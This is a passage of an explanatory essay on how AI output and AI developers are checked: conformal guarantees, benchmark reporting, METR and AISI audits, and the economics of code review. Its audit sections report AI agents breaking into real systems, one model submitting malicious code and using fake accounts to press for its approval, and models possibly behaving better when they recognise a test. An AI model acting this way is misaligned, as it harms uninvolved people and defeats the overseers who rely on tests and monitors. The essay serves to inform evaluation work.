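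*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains that the guarantee limits the chance of releasing a wrong answer across all questions, which differs from the error rate among the answers users see. If a system answers 10% of questions and releases wrong answers to 5% of all questions, half of the answers users see are wrong.

The guarantee also depends on *exchangeability*, the assumption that every order of the old and new questions is equally likely. This assumption fails if users start asking harder questions. It can also fail when the questions stay the same but the model changes. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models and found that the guarantee could fail when someone compressed the model to save memory or changed how randomly it chose its words.

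*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a bound on how far the 5% limit can rise when the scores change. The bound depends on the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. If this distance is 10 percentage points, the 5% limit could rise to as much as 15%. Measuring the distance requires data from the new conditions, so the company has to keep collecting fresh examples.

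### Cheap screening before costly checks

Confidence scores are one way to screen many outputs cheaply before checking a few of them carefully. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, calculates how much such screening can help. A person screens *K* records and carefully checks *B* of them. Only a share *q* of the records is informative, meaning that a check would reveal something useful. The main result is a limit on how much the person can learn:

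information gained ≤ *I* × *B* × (*q* + 0.59 √(*JK*/*B*))

Here *I* is the information from checking one informative record, and *J* measures how much the screening score reveals about whether a record is informative. Both are in bits. If the person chose records at random, a share *q* of the checks would be informative. The second term is the most that screening can add to this share. It grows with the square root of *K*/*B*, the number of records screened for each careful check.

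For example, suppose that 1% of 10,000 AI-generated research ideas are worth pursuing, and a laboratory can test 100. Testing at random would find one good idea on average. If a weak screening score has a *J* of 0.001 bits, compared with 0.08 for a perfect score, the formula gives an upper limit of about 20 good ideas among the 100 tests.

This is a ceiling, and the actual number may be far lower. If the scores, expressed as log-odds, follow a bell curve, screening of this quality finds only two or three good ideas. Generating and screening four times as many ideas raises the ceiling to about 38, but the bell-curve estimate rises only to about three. Large gains require scores with a *heavy tail*, where a few records score far above the rest. You's proposed test is therefore to double the number of screened records and see whether the best few candidates improve. If they don't, the laboratory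 would probably gain more from a better scoring method than from more ideas.

The analysis also assumes that records are independent and that no person or AI model is gaming the screening score.

### Why announced successes are a poor sample

People often judge AI systems by the successes their developers announce. But a developer can announce ten successes whether its system solved 1% of 1,000 problems or half of 20, and readers can't tell which unless the developer also reports the failures. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes AI's results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". OpenAI's October release was more informative than most because the company disclosed that its 372 results came from about 4,000 attempted problems.

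*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) lists further information that developers often leave out: the number of attempts, the computing cost, the human help, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) adds that different models rarely attempt the same problems. Its benchmark addresses these gaps with 68 open conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean.

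| Problem with announcements | Remedy in FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|
| Developers don't report failures | The results cover all 68 conjectures |
| Attempts and costs are unknown | Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours |
| People may have helped | The models work alone |
| The solution may already exist | Every conjecture was open in August 2026 |
| Models attempt different problems | Every model gets the same conjectures |

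GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved one of Erdős's oldest conjectures, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count this result because it cost $405. A company announcing its successes would have had no reason to leave it out.

They also made extra attempts with larger budgets and different settings, which brought Astra's total to five solved conjectures. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run. Someone who saw only the five solutions would think Astra more than twice as capable as the benchmark run suggests, and wouldn't know how much more the extra three had cost.

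By the rule of three, a model that solved none of the 68 problems could still have a success rate of up to about 4% on similar problems, which is higher than Astra's 3%, so a score of zero is weak evidence that Astra is stronger. The repeated attempts are better evidence. Astra solved the same two conjectures on every attempt, six for one and four for the other, while each of the other models failed on both.

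Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, chose these conjectures because they seemed especially interesting and difficult, so 3% isn't an estimate for open problems in general. A fixed set also becomes less useful as people and AI systems solve its problems, because later models may learn the published solutions in training. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. That leaves 51 for testing models trained on those solutions, and a model that solved none of the 51 could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%.

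## Auditing a model instead of each output

A benchmark with a fixed set of problems measures a model rather than a single answer, and can reduce how much people have to check later. Suppose that checking a report costs $5 and catches any error, and that a missed error costs $200. If 10% of a model's reports are wrong, each check avoids an expected loss of $20, so every report is worth checking. If testing the model shows that fewer than 1% are wrong, a check avoids an expected loss of less than $2 and isn't worth the cost. But if a missed error would cost $100,000, checking is still worth the cost at an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

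An *audit* examines a model or its developer instead of a single output. It can cover how the company trained the model and whether its safeguards work, which no one can learn from one output. Audits also matter for AI agents that act on their own, because an agent can do damage, such as deleting a database, before anyone reviews its log.

### From a claim to a published finding

An audit starts with a claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that there is a low risk of catastrophe from *misalignment*, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. Eight narrower claims support this conclusion, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have affected all of a model's behaviour without anyone noticing.

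Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. An auditor needs to know what would make a claim false, and "unlikely" could mean one chance in five or one in fifty. Cotra, who works at METR, would rather see investigators produce new evidence about the risks than grade companies' arguments.

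The auditor then needs access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company let METR test its most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

METR's test tasks have included hacking its own infrastructure and working out how to imitate sunlight, according to its June progress report (METR, 2026). In a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI, agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and current agents can finish some tasks that would take a person weeks.

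Tests show what a model does on set tasks. Auditors examine records to find out what it has done at other times. For example, Anthropic searched about 141,000 *transcripts*, the logs of what a model wrote and did, and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company found that set only while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude read the 9.2 million flagged, and found no further cases as serious.

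Preparing for an outside evaluator led the company to find an incident that its first search had missed. But the second search relied on Claude to judge records of Claude's behaviour, and a model can overlook the same things as the model it checks.

Auditors also test the safeguards. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and in October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Safeguards can also fail without an attacker. A commentary on Anthropic's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a *classifier*, a program meant to catch dangerous requests.

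Finally, the auditor reaches a finding and publishes it. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version.

### What a test before release can show

Companies often invite outsiders to test a model shortly before releasing it. OpenAI arranged external tests of GPT-5 in areas such as long autonomous tasks, deception and attacks on computer systems. A successful attack proves that the model can carry one out under the test conditions, but a failed attack proves much less. If a model fails a task in ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Someone with better prompts, better tools or more money might get it to succeed more often.

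A test can also become too easy to be informative. According to the same commentary, models now score near the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, so those tests can no longer measure how much more capable a new model is than the last one.

The timing of these tests is another weakness. In a January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR argued that testing before release does not adequately manage the risk. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a test of the finished product comes too late for anything that goes wrong in that time. The *Frontier Risk Report* therefore assesses companies instead of single models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

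### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better when it recognises that somebody is testing it. Suppose that evaluators run *n* tests and see no misbehaviour, but the model recognises a share *r* of them and always behaves well in those. Only the other *n*(1 − *r*) tests are informative, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour elsewhere of

3 / (*n*(1 − *r*))

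The limit is 1% if the model recognises none of 300 tests, and 10% if it recognises 90% of them. Evaluators can look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so evaluators usually know only a lower bound for *r*.

An accident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard this is to resolve. In July 2026, the institute was testing how well AI agents could attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters during tests to find out what they can do. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers and discovered that some agents had acted against real people and organisations.

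According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute's investigation found that agents had gone beyond the permitted scope in ten of 122 runs across seven models. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious one, the model submitted malicious code to a software project whose developer was not involved in the test, then used fake accounts to press for its approval. Nobody approved the code, and the institute knows of no real-world harm, as Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports.

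Nine of 43 runs is 21%. Even at that rate, evaluators who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The test was also flawed, because the intended solution to some tasks required going through a part of the network that the instructions placed off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden part in seven of ten runs with such instructions.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on 23 October, UK AISI replayed the most serious scenario. Mythos 5 did not attack less often when told that its target was a real and unrelated person, although when the researchers asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. An auditor who only questioned the model about right and wrong would have judged it too favourably.

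Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic suggests that better training may explain part of the improvement. The institute can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised the test. Either explanation would lead to the same good results in a test the models recognise, and the difference would show only when they believe the task is real. Evaluators could learn more by building tests that are more like ordinary work, or by examining records of ordinary use.

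A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as part of a test. In the four incidents Anthropic described in September, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. So evaluators who want realistic tests also have to contain them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct of Mythos 5 "a severe form of dishonesty". It also says that open internet access was standard in the institute's security tests at the time but no longer is.

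### METR's review of a "low" risk

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR on 20 October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

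METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If METR's reason is the right one, the conclusion could stop being true as soon as Anthropic has a much more capable model, even if nothing else changes.

They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. An audit also has a false acceptance rate, the share of unsafe models it would pass, and the criticism is in effect that nobody knows this rate. Developers can learn something about it by training models with known flaws and checking whether evaluators find the flaws, much as employers plant errors to test reviewers. Anthropic cites its experience with adversarially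 designed training as one reason to think that hidden, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers had only the more favourable picture and no way to correct it.

Anthropic doesn't treat the matter as settled either. It had raised its own rating from "very low" to "low" since the previous report, and it lists several ways it could be wrong. For example, its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, or their abilities may change suddenly as they get larger. It says it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's review or remove any part of it,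 but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

METR had reached the same conclusion as Anthropic for different reasons before. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and that it counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate research in an important field.

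A lack of reported problems is reasonable evidence in favor of a weak model that many people use. It is weaker evidence for a strong model that only its developer uses, because the developer may be the only one able to notice a problem.

In November METR reviewed another section of the August report, this time with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Models can cross such a threshold while the risk is still low, because it is meant to leave time to prepare.

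This time, readers could check much less of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table describing the evidence it could and could not discuss. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, but the redactions prevent outsiders from examining it.

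### Evaluators inside the companies

METR got its greater access under terms that Anthropic had announced on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team would get access like an employee's because the company wants outsiders to understand its systems as well as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices using company equipment. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements that it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

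| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Six METR staff; SecureBio and Accenture on narrower terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they see | METR: internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope |
| Who publishes | METR publishes its own risk assessments; the others have more limited rights | Each assessor publishes independently |
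| What the company can do to a report | Require narrow redactions, but not veto METR's reports | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic's terms give one evaluator a wide view, while OpenAI's divide the work among four. Four organisations with different methods are less likely to miss the same problem, but all four could miss one that none of their agreed scopes covers. METR works at both companies, so it can compare them, but a mistake in its methods could affect both assessments.

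Anthropic can no longer veto an unfavourable report by METR, which makes METR more independent. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) makes this change its main point. Anthropic's right to redact is still powerful, as the November assessment showed, but METR can tell readers when Anthropic has used it and whether an important finding depends on the missing material. Readers can then at least discount a conclusion whose evidence is hidden. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay could also be important, because a finding that arrives after a release can't influence the decision to release.

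Companies have some reason to be cautious about giving evaluators access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with the same access as a leading developer's employees would be a far more attractive target.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people for the job, close personal ties to Anthropic, and no authority that the company couldn't take away. Anthropic published its terms a month after the post appeared, and they only partly address these objections.

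Six people spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan flagged would need almost 13 years of full-time work, which supports the complaint about staffing. METR will have to sample records and let AI models do most of the reading, so its work will have the weaknesses of both methods. It has money to hire, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, but people with the necessary skills may be harder to find. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told reporters that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access.

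Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Anthropic's criteria for independence cover money and operations, and rule out evaluators who own shares in the company, but they cover friendship in less detail. Requiring complete separation would exclude many of the people who know enough to evaluate a frontier model, so publishing the evidence is probably the more practical protection. Cotra makes a similar argument. If evaluators have to show their evidence and methods, outside scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and a company gains less by choosing a friendly one.

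### Levels of assurance

An AI audit can be anything from a week of tests to years of inspection. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to develop auditing standards. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, covers time-limited audits of particular systems. The highest, AAL-4, calls for continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Countries would need that level of assurance before they could rely on each other's promises in a treaty.

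Most pre-release tests belong near the bottom of this scale. METR's October review is hard to place any higher, since it drew only on a document that Anthropic wrote. Employee-like access ranks well above that, because the evaluators stay on and can look for evidence that nobody has selected for them, but it is still far below the top level. Anthropic apparently didn't want to hide the transcripts it overlooked in July, but it didn't find them until it prepared material for METR. An evaluator who depends on a company's own systems for records would have much more difficulty finding something the company was hiding.

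A label of this kind would help users most if it included the limits of the finding. A hospital can't tell from "AAL-2" alone whether it can stop checking a model's discharge letters. It also needs to know which model and tasks the auditors tested, what error rate they can support, and when the result expires.

### Accountants and bank examiners

The obvious precedent for an AI audit is the financial audit, in which an outside accountant checks a sample of a company's transactions and gives an opinion that investors can use without examining the books themselves. Accountants have detailed rules about, for example, when a company may record a sale, and they can ask a bank to confirm a balance. But Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. There is also no outside party who can confirm a model's intentions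 as a bank confirms a balance. A model may also behave differently during a test, a problem auditors don't have with a ledger.

A claim that a model is low-risk is a forecast, so an audit supporting it may no longer be valid after new training, new tools or a new kind of user. Financial audits have less of this problem because accounts mostly describe the past. An audit of last year's sales, for example, stays valid when the company opens a new shop.

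The comparison with accounting is most useful as a warning about independence. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be agreeable. The law therefore restricts auditors' ties to their clients, but no comparable rules bind AI evaluators. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

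Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers to compare embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison fits the daily work fairly well, since embedded evaluators can follow a company's decisions as they happen instead of reading about them months later. METR's position is better in one respect, because it publishes its findings, while bank examiners' reports are generally confidential.

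Bank examiners have authority that METR lacks. A bank can't send its examiners home, and they can require it to hand over documents or change its practices. METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge doesn't let METR order anyone to delay a release. Even legal power isn't always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses at the bank but hadn't made sure it fixed them quickly enough. An evaluator without legal power can only publish a warning and rely on the company, its customers or a government to act on it.

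## Whether checking has kept pace with output

METR's six evaluators at Anthropic can't read every transcript, and programmers at many companies can't promptly review every change to their code. The model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, predicts that checking will also fall behind output across the economy, because the cost of producing work is falling much faster than the cost of checking it.

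### The cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it

The model assigns two costs to every task. The *cost to automate* is

*c*ₐ = *H* / (*C* × *K*)

where *H* measures how complex the task is, *C* is computing power, and *K* is the public and proprietary knowledge that AI systems can use. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. The *cost to verify* is

*c*ₕ = *w* × *t* / *S*

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is how long a mistake takes to show itself, and *S* is the expert's experience. A compiler reports some errors within milliseconds, but a venture capital fund may wait years to learn whether an investment was good. The wait counts as a cost because whoever approved the work is responsible for it in the meantime. Experience lowers the cost, since an expert can often foresee a failure, but experts also charge more. If one reviewer has twice the experience of another and three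 times the wage, a check by the first costs half as much again.

Automating a task is worthwhile if *c*ₐ is below the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. Verifying the result is worthwhile if *c*ₕ is below *B*, the most that anyone will spend to check it. These two limits divide tasks into four zones, shown here with an example of each.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
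|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: fixing a function that has good tests | Runaway Risk Zone: writing a company's ten-year strategy |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a leaking pipe | Pure Tacit Zone: bringing up a child |

The top right zone is the dangerous one. An AI can write a persuasive strategy in minutes, but no one can tell whether it is good until the company has followed it.

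Let *m*ₐ be the share of all tasks that are cheap to automate, and *m*ₕ the share that people can afford to verify. The *verifiable share*, *s*ᵥ, is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. The *measurability gap* is

Δ*m* = *m*ₐ − *m*ₕ

Suppose there are 100 tasks. AI can do 60 of them cheaply, people can afford to check 50, and 40 are in both groups. The verifiable share is 40%, and the gap between the share AI can do cheaply and the share people can afford to check is 10 percentage points. This gap understates the problem, because nobody can afford to check 20 of the tasks that AI does cheaply. If people could afford to check 70 tasks and the overlap stayed at 40, the gap would be minus 10 points, but the same 20 tasks would still go unchecked. Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge this. The better measure is *m*ₐ − *s*ᵥ, the share AI can do cheaply minus the verifiable share, which is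 20% in both cases.

The damage also depends on how much of the unchecked work is bad. In this example, AI does 60 kinds of task and nobody checks a third of them. If AI carries out a million tasks, a third of them unchecked, and 3% of the unchecked ones go against what people wanted, the result is 10,000 harmful outputs. Doubling the number of tasks doubles the harm unless the share that goes unchecked or the failure rate among unchecked tasks falls.

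### Whether checking has to take human time

The prediction that the gap will widen follows from the assumption that more computing power pushes *m*ₐ toward 100%, while *m*ₕ depends mainly on human experience, which nobody can manufacture. The prediction also depends heavily on how verification is defined. In the model, a check that becomes measurable, like a unit test, counts as execution, and only what people still have to judge counts as verification. By that definition, verification will always take human time, regardless of what technology can do.

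That is a reasonable way to study which jobs will remain for people, but it can mislead someone who wants to know how much AI output goes unchecked. When the proof checker nanoda checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in under half an hour, it replaced an enormous amount of refereeing, but human verification capacity, as the model defines it, didn't change.

Under the formulas, machines could help with checking more than the prediction suggests. A test that exposes a mistake in seconds shortens *t*, which lowers the cost to verify and raises *m*ₕ. Catalini, Hui and Wu accept that people can safely use AI to find mathematical proofs or the shapes of proteins, because the answers are easy to check. They also consider using AI to check AI, the cost of which falls as computing power grows, as does the cost to automate. If those checks were reliable, *m*ₕ could grow along with *m*ₐ.

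They reject this possibility because the checker and the producer may have the same blind spots. More tasks would then seem verified while the work drifted from what people wanted. Their model represents this with a penalty for correlated errors, which they assume to be much larger than 1 without estimating it from data. The right size surely varies. A proof kernel doesn't share the blind spots of the model that wrote the proof, but Davidson and colleagues found that language models from different developers can share errors more often than chance would predict. The widening gap is therefore a plausible forecast for work that only people or AI judges can assess, but a poor one for work with a formal specification.

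The model also predicts that human experience will shrink, because AI takes over the routine tasks on which junior staff learn. Li Gan (2026) reviews the evidence in *Execution and Evaluation* and finds it unsettled. In payroll data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to others after late 2022. But these occupations are often suited to remote work, and in another study, accounting for this sharply reduced AI's apparent effect on hiring. Gan's own test found no effect on employment at entry age, though it couldn't measure hiring directly. Even if there are fewer juniors today, that wouldn't reduce the number of senior reviewers for several years, so if there is too little checking now, growing output is a more likely cause than a loss of experts.

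### The share of output that gets checked

Gan gives a simple equation for what happens when output grows and the number of reviewers doesn't:

checked share = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *V* / (*kG*)

Here *a* is the share of checking that machines can do at any volume, *G* is the number of outputs, *k* is the human time each remaining check takes, and *V* is the human time available. *a* can't exceed 100%.

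In Gan's example, machines check 20% of the output and people have time to check half of the rest, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If output doubles, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 40%. Machines would have to check about 47% to bring the share back to 60% with the same staff. The table extends the calculation to larger increases.

| Output compared with the start | Checked share if machines still do 20% | Machine share needed to keep 60% |
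|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 60% | 20% |
| 2 times | 40% | 47% |
| 4 times | 30% | 54% |
| 10 times | 24% | 58% |

The first doubling requires by far the largest change. After that, the machine share rises slowly toward 60%, where machines do nearly all the checking that gets done. A tool that halved the human time per check would also offset the first doubling, but the next doubling would require another halving.

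The share of output that gets checked can stay constant while the quality of checking declines, because the equation leaves out how good the checks are. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the errors in what they read and automated tests catch 40% of the errors in what they test. At first, people check 40% of the output and machines check another 20%, which catches 40% of all errors. After output has doubled, people check 13% and machines check 47%. The checked share is still 60%, but the checks catch only 29% of all errors.

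Some outputs also take longer to review than others, so *Flow-by-Flow* measures the load as the number of outputs multiplied by the review time each needs. For example, a patent application with three claims and a ten-page description counts as one submission, and so does one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity once postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Hiring the same number of reviewers every year helps for longer, but it can't keep up with compound growth.

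Better AI doesn't necessarily solve this. In the paper's example, applications to the review agency tripled, so halving the error rate wasn't enough; it would have had to fall to a third of its original level just to keep the number of harmful approvals the same. Halving an AI's error rate reduces the total number of errors only if volume less than doubles.

### Code review in several hundred companies

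Software provides the most detailed evidence of what happens in practice, because companies' systems record who reviews each change and when it is submitted and approved. Programmers submit changes as *pull requests*, and in most companies a colleague must approve each one before it becomes part of the product.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineers' work. They compared firms that adopted AI coding agents with firms that adopted them later or not at all. If code output rose by 50% in the first group and by 20% in the second, they would attribute the difference to the agents. This works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the adoption date depends partly on how long a firm takes to complete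 legal approval, security checks and pilot projects, and that delay probably has little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

The August 2026 version of the study covers 718 firms up to March. A revised version from 14 November covers 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers up to August. Woodruff (2026) gives its main results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Effect of adopting AI agents | August version | November version |
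|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished work (resolved issues) | No significant increase | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | More | +38.6% |

An "issue" is a task in the firm's planning software, and the firm marks it as resolved once the code is in use. The August estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12% in resolved issues, and the November figure is slightly above that limit. Both estimates could be right, because the later data include five more months and a different set of firms, and agents improved during that time. In both versions, firms wrote much more code but finished only a little more work. In the November figures, each finished issue took about 19% more pull requests than before.

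The missing output was waiting for review. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for someone to start reviewing them, and the reviews lasted 58.5% longer. These are probably elapsed times that include interruptions. If reviewers had worked 58.5% longer on each of 35.7% more pull requests, their total labour would have more than doubled, but Chen and Stratton estimate that it rose by 43.4%.

That is still slightly more than the increase in pull requests. Firms found the time by moving people away from coding, where labour fell by 22.7%. The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff had claimed in an essay two days earlier that most teams respond to a large amount of AI code by approving it unread, but withdrew the claim after reading the study. At these firms, then, people still checked code as thoroughly, but not fast enough to keep up with output.

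This may not hold everywhere. As Woodruff observes, a firm that pays for engineering analytics is probably more disciplined than most, and the study has no data on outages, which matter more than the number of bug reports. Some faults also appear only after the period the study covered.

Firms also can't keep moving people from coding to review indefinitely. If the total labour for coding and review stayed the same, the two percentages imply that coding took about 1.9 times as much labour as review before the agents arrived. Even moving everyone from coding to review would then only roughly triple review labour. New staff would be slow to help, because a firm's capacity for review depends on how many people understand each part of its software, and that understanding takes time to build. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code.

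Chen and Stratton also used their model to project software output to 2031. If review stays at its current speed, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, to almost three times the level in the first case. Five-year projections about AI deserve little trust, but the difference indicates how much a firm could gain from faster review. Woodruff fears that managers who want this gain will be tempted to shorten reviews by letting software approve changes that nobody has read. The average time to approval would then fall, as it would if review had really improved.

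### More code or worse drafts

A review queue can grow because reviewers get more pull requests or because the pull requests need more correction. Suppose a team receives 100 pull requests, sends one in five back for changes, and reviews those a second time, for a total of 120 reviews. If agents raise the number of pull requests to 136, the team needs 163 reviews. If it also has to send back two in five, it needs 190. Of the 70 extra reviews, 43 come from the larger volume and 27 from the higher rate of returns.

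Chen and Stratton's data contain signs of both. Higher volume alone would make people wait longer, but it wouldn't explain why a larger share of changes needed revision or why reviewers wrote more comments on each. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the August version, requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed the same. That would rule out the possibility that reviewers requested more changes only because there was more code to review in each pull request.

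Reviewers might also have become stricter. One of the 21 engineers interviewed for the study said their company began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code after such code caused outages. A rule like that lengthens the queue and produces more objections even if the drafts are no worse. Reviewers may also check work more closely when they know an AI wrote it. But the maintainers in METR's experiment rejected many AI patches without knowing who had written them, which suggests that draft quality is part of the explanation.

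If the review queue is long because there is more code, adding reviewers would shorten it. If it is long because the code is worse, the company would do better to have programmers read and test what their agents write before submitting it, since a fault takes less work to fix before a second person has to find and explain it. Pipeline Mag quotes a junior engineer whose queue had a simpler cause, which better code would not have fixed. The project allowed only one senior engineer to approve changes, and that person could look at the junior's work about once a week.

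### From code to released programs

Code still has to go through other steps after approval before users benefit. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed public software projects through several stages and found that the effect of AI tools shrank at each one. Coding activity rose by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total app use.

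They explain this with the *weak-link* hypothesis, under which the slowest step limits the whole process. The strength of the limit depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort. A simplified version of their model shows what this means. If AI effort *x* and human effort *h* both start at 1 and count equally, output is

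(½ *x*⁻³ + ½ *h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If people work as much as before, doubling AI effort raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by 2.8, the measured rise in coding activity, raises output by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26%. A firm in this position would gain far more from a modest increase in how much work its people can do, including reviewing.

The study doesn't show how much of the limit comes from checking rather than from other human work, such as deciding what to build, agreeing on it with colleagues and persuading others to use it. The flat figure for app use is weak evidence about verification, since people have only so many hours a day to use apps, however good they are. A blog post with the same title, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), objects to treating software as a production line running from lines of code through files and projects to releases,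 because one small change may routinely alter fifty files. Its writer still takes the figures as evidence of human gatekeeping and coordination at the later stages.

Quartz (2026) points out that coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025 and that code can take weeks or months to reach users, so part of the gap may reflect that delay. The data also leave out companies' internal software, but Chen and Stratton studied that kind of work and found the same pattern with a different method, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to public projects.

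### When machines do the reviewing

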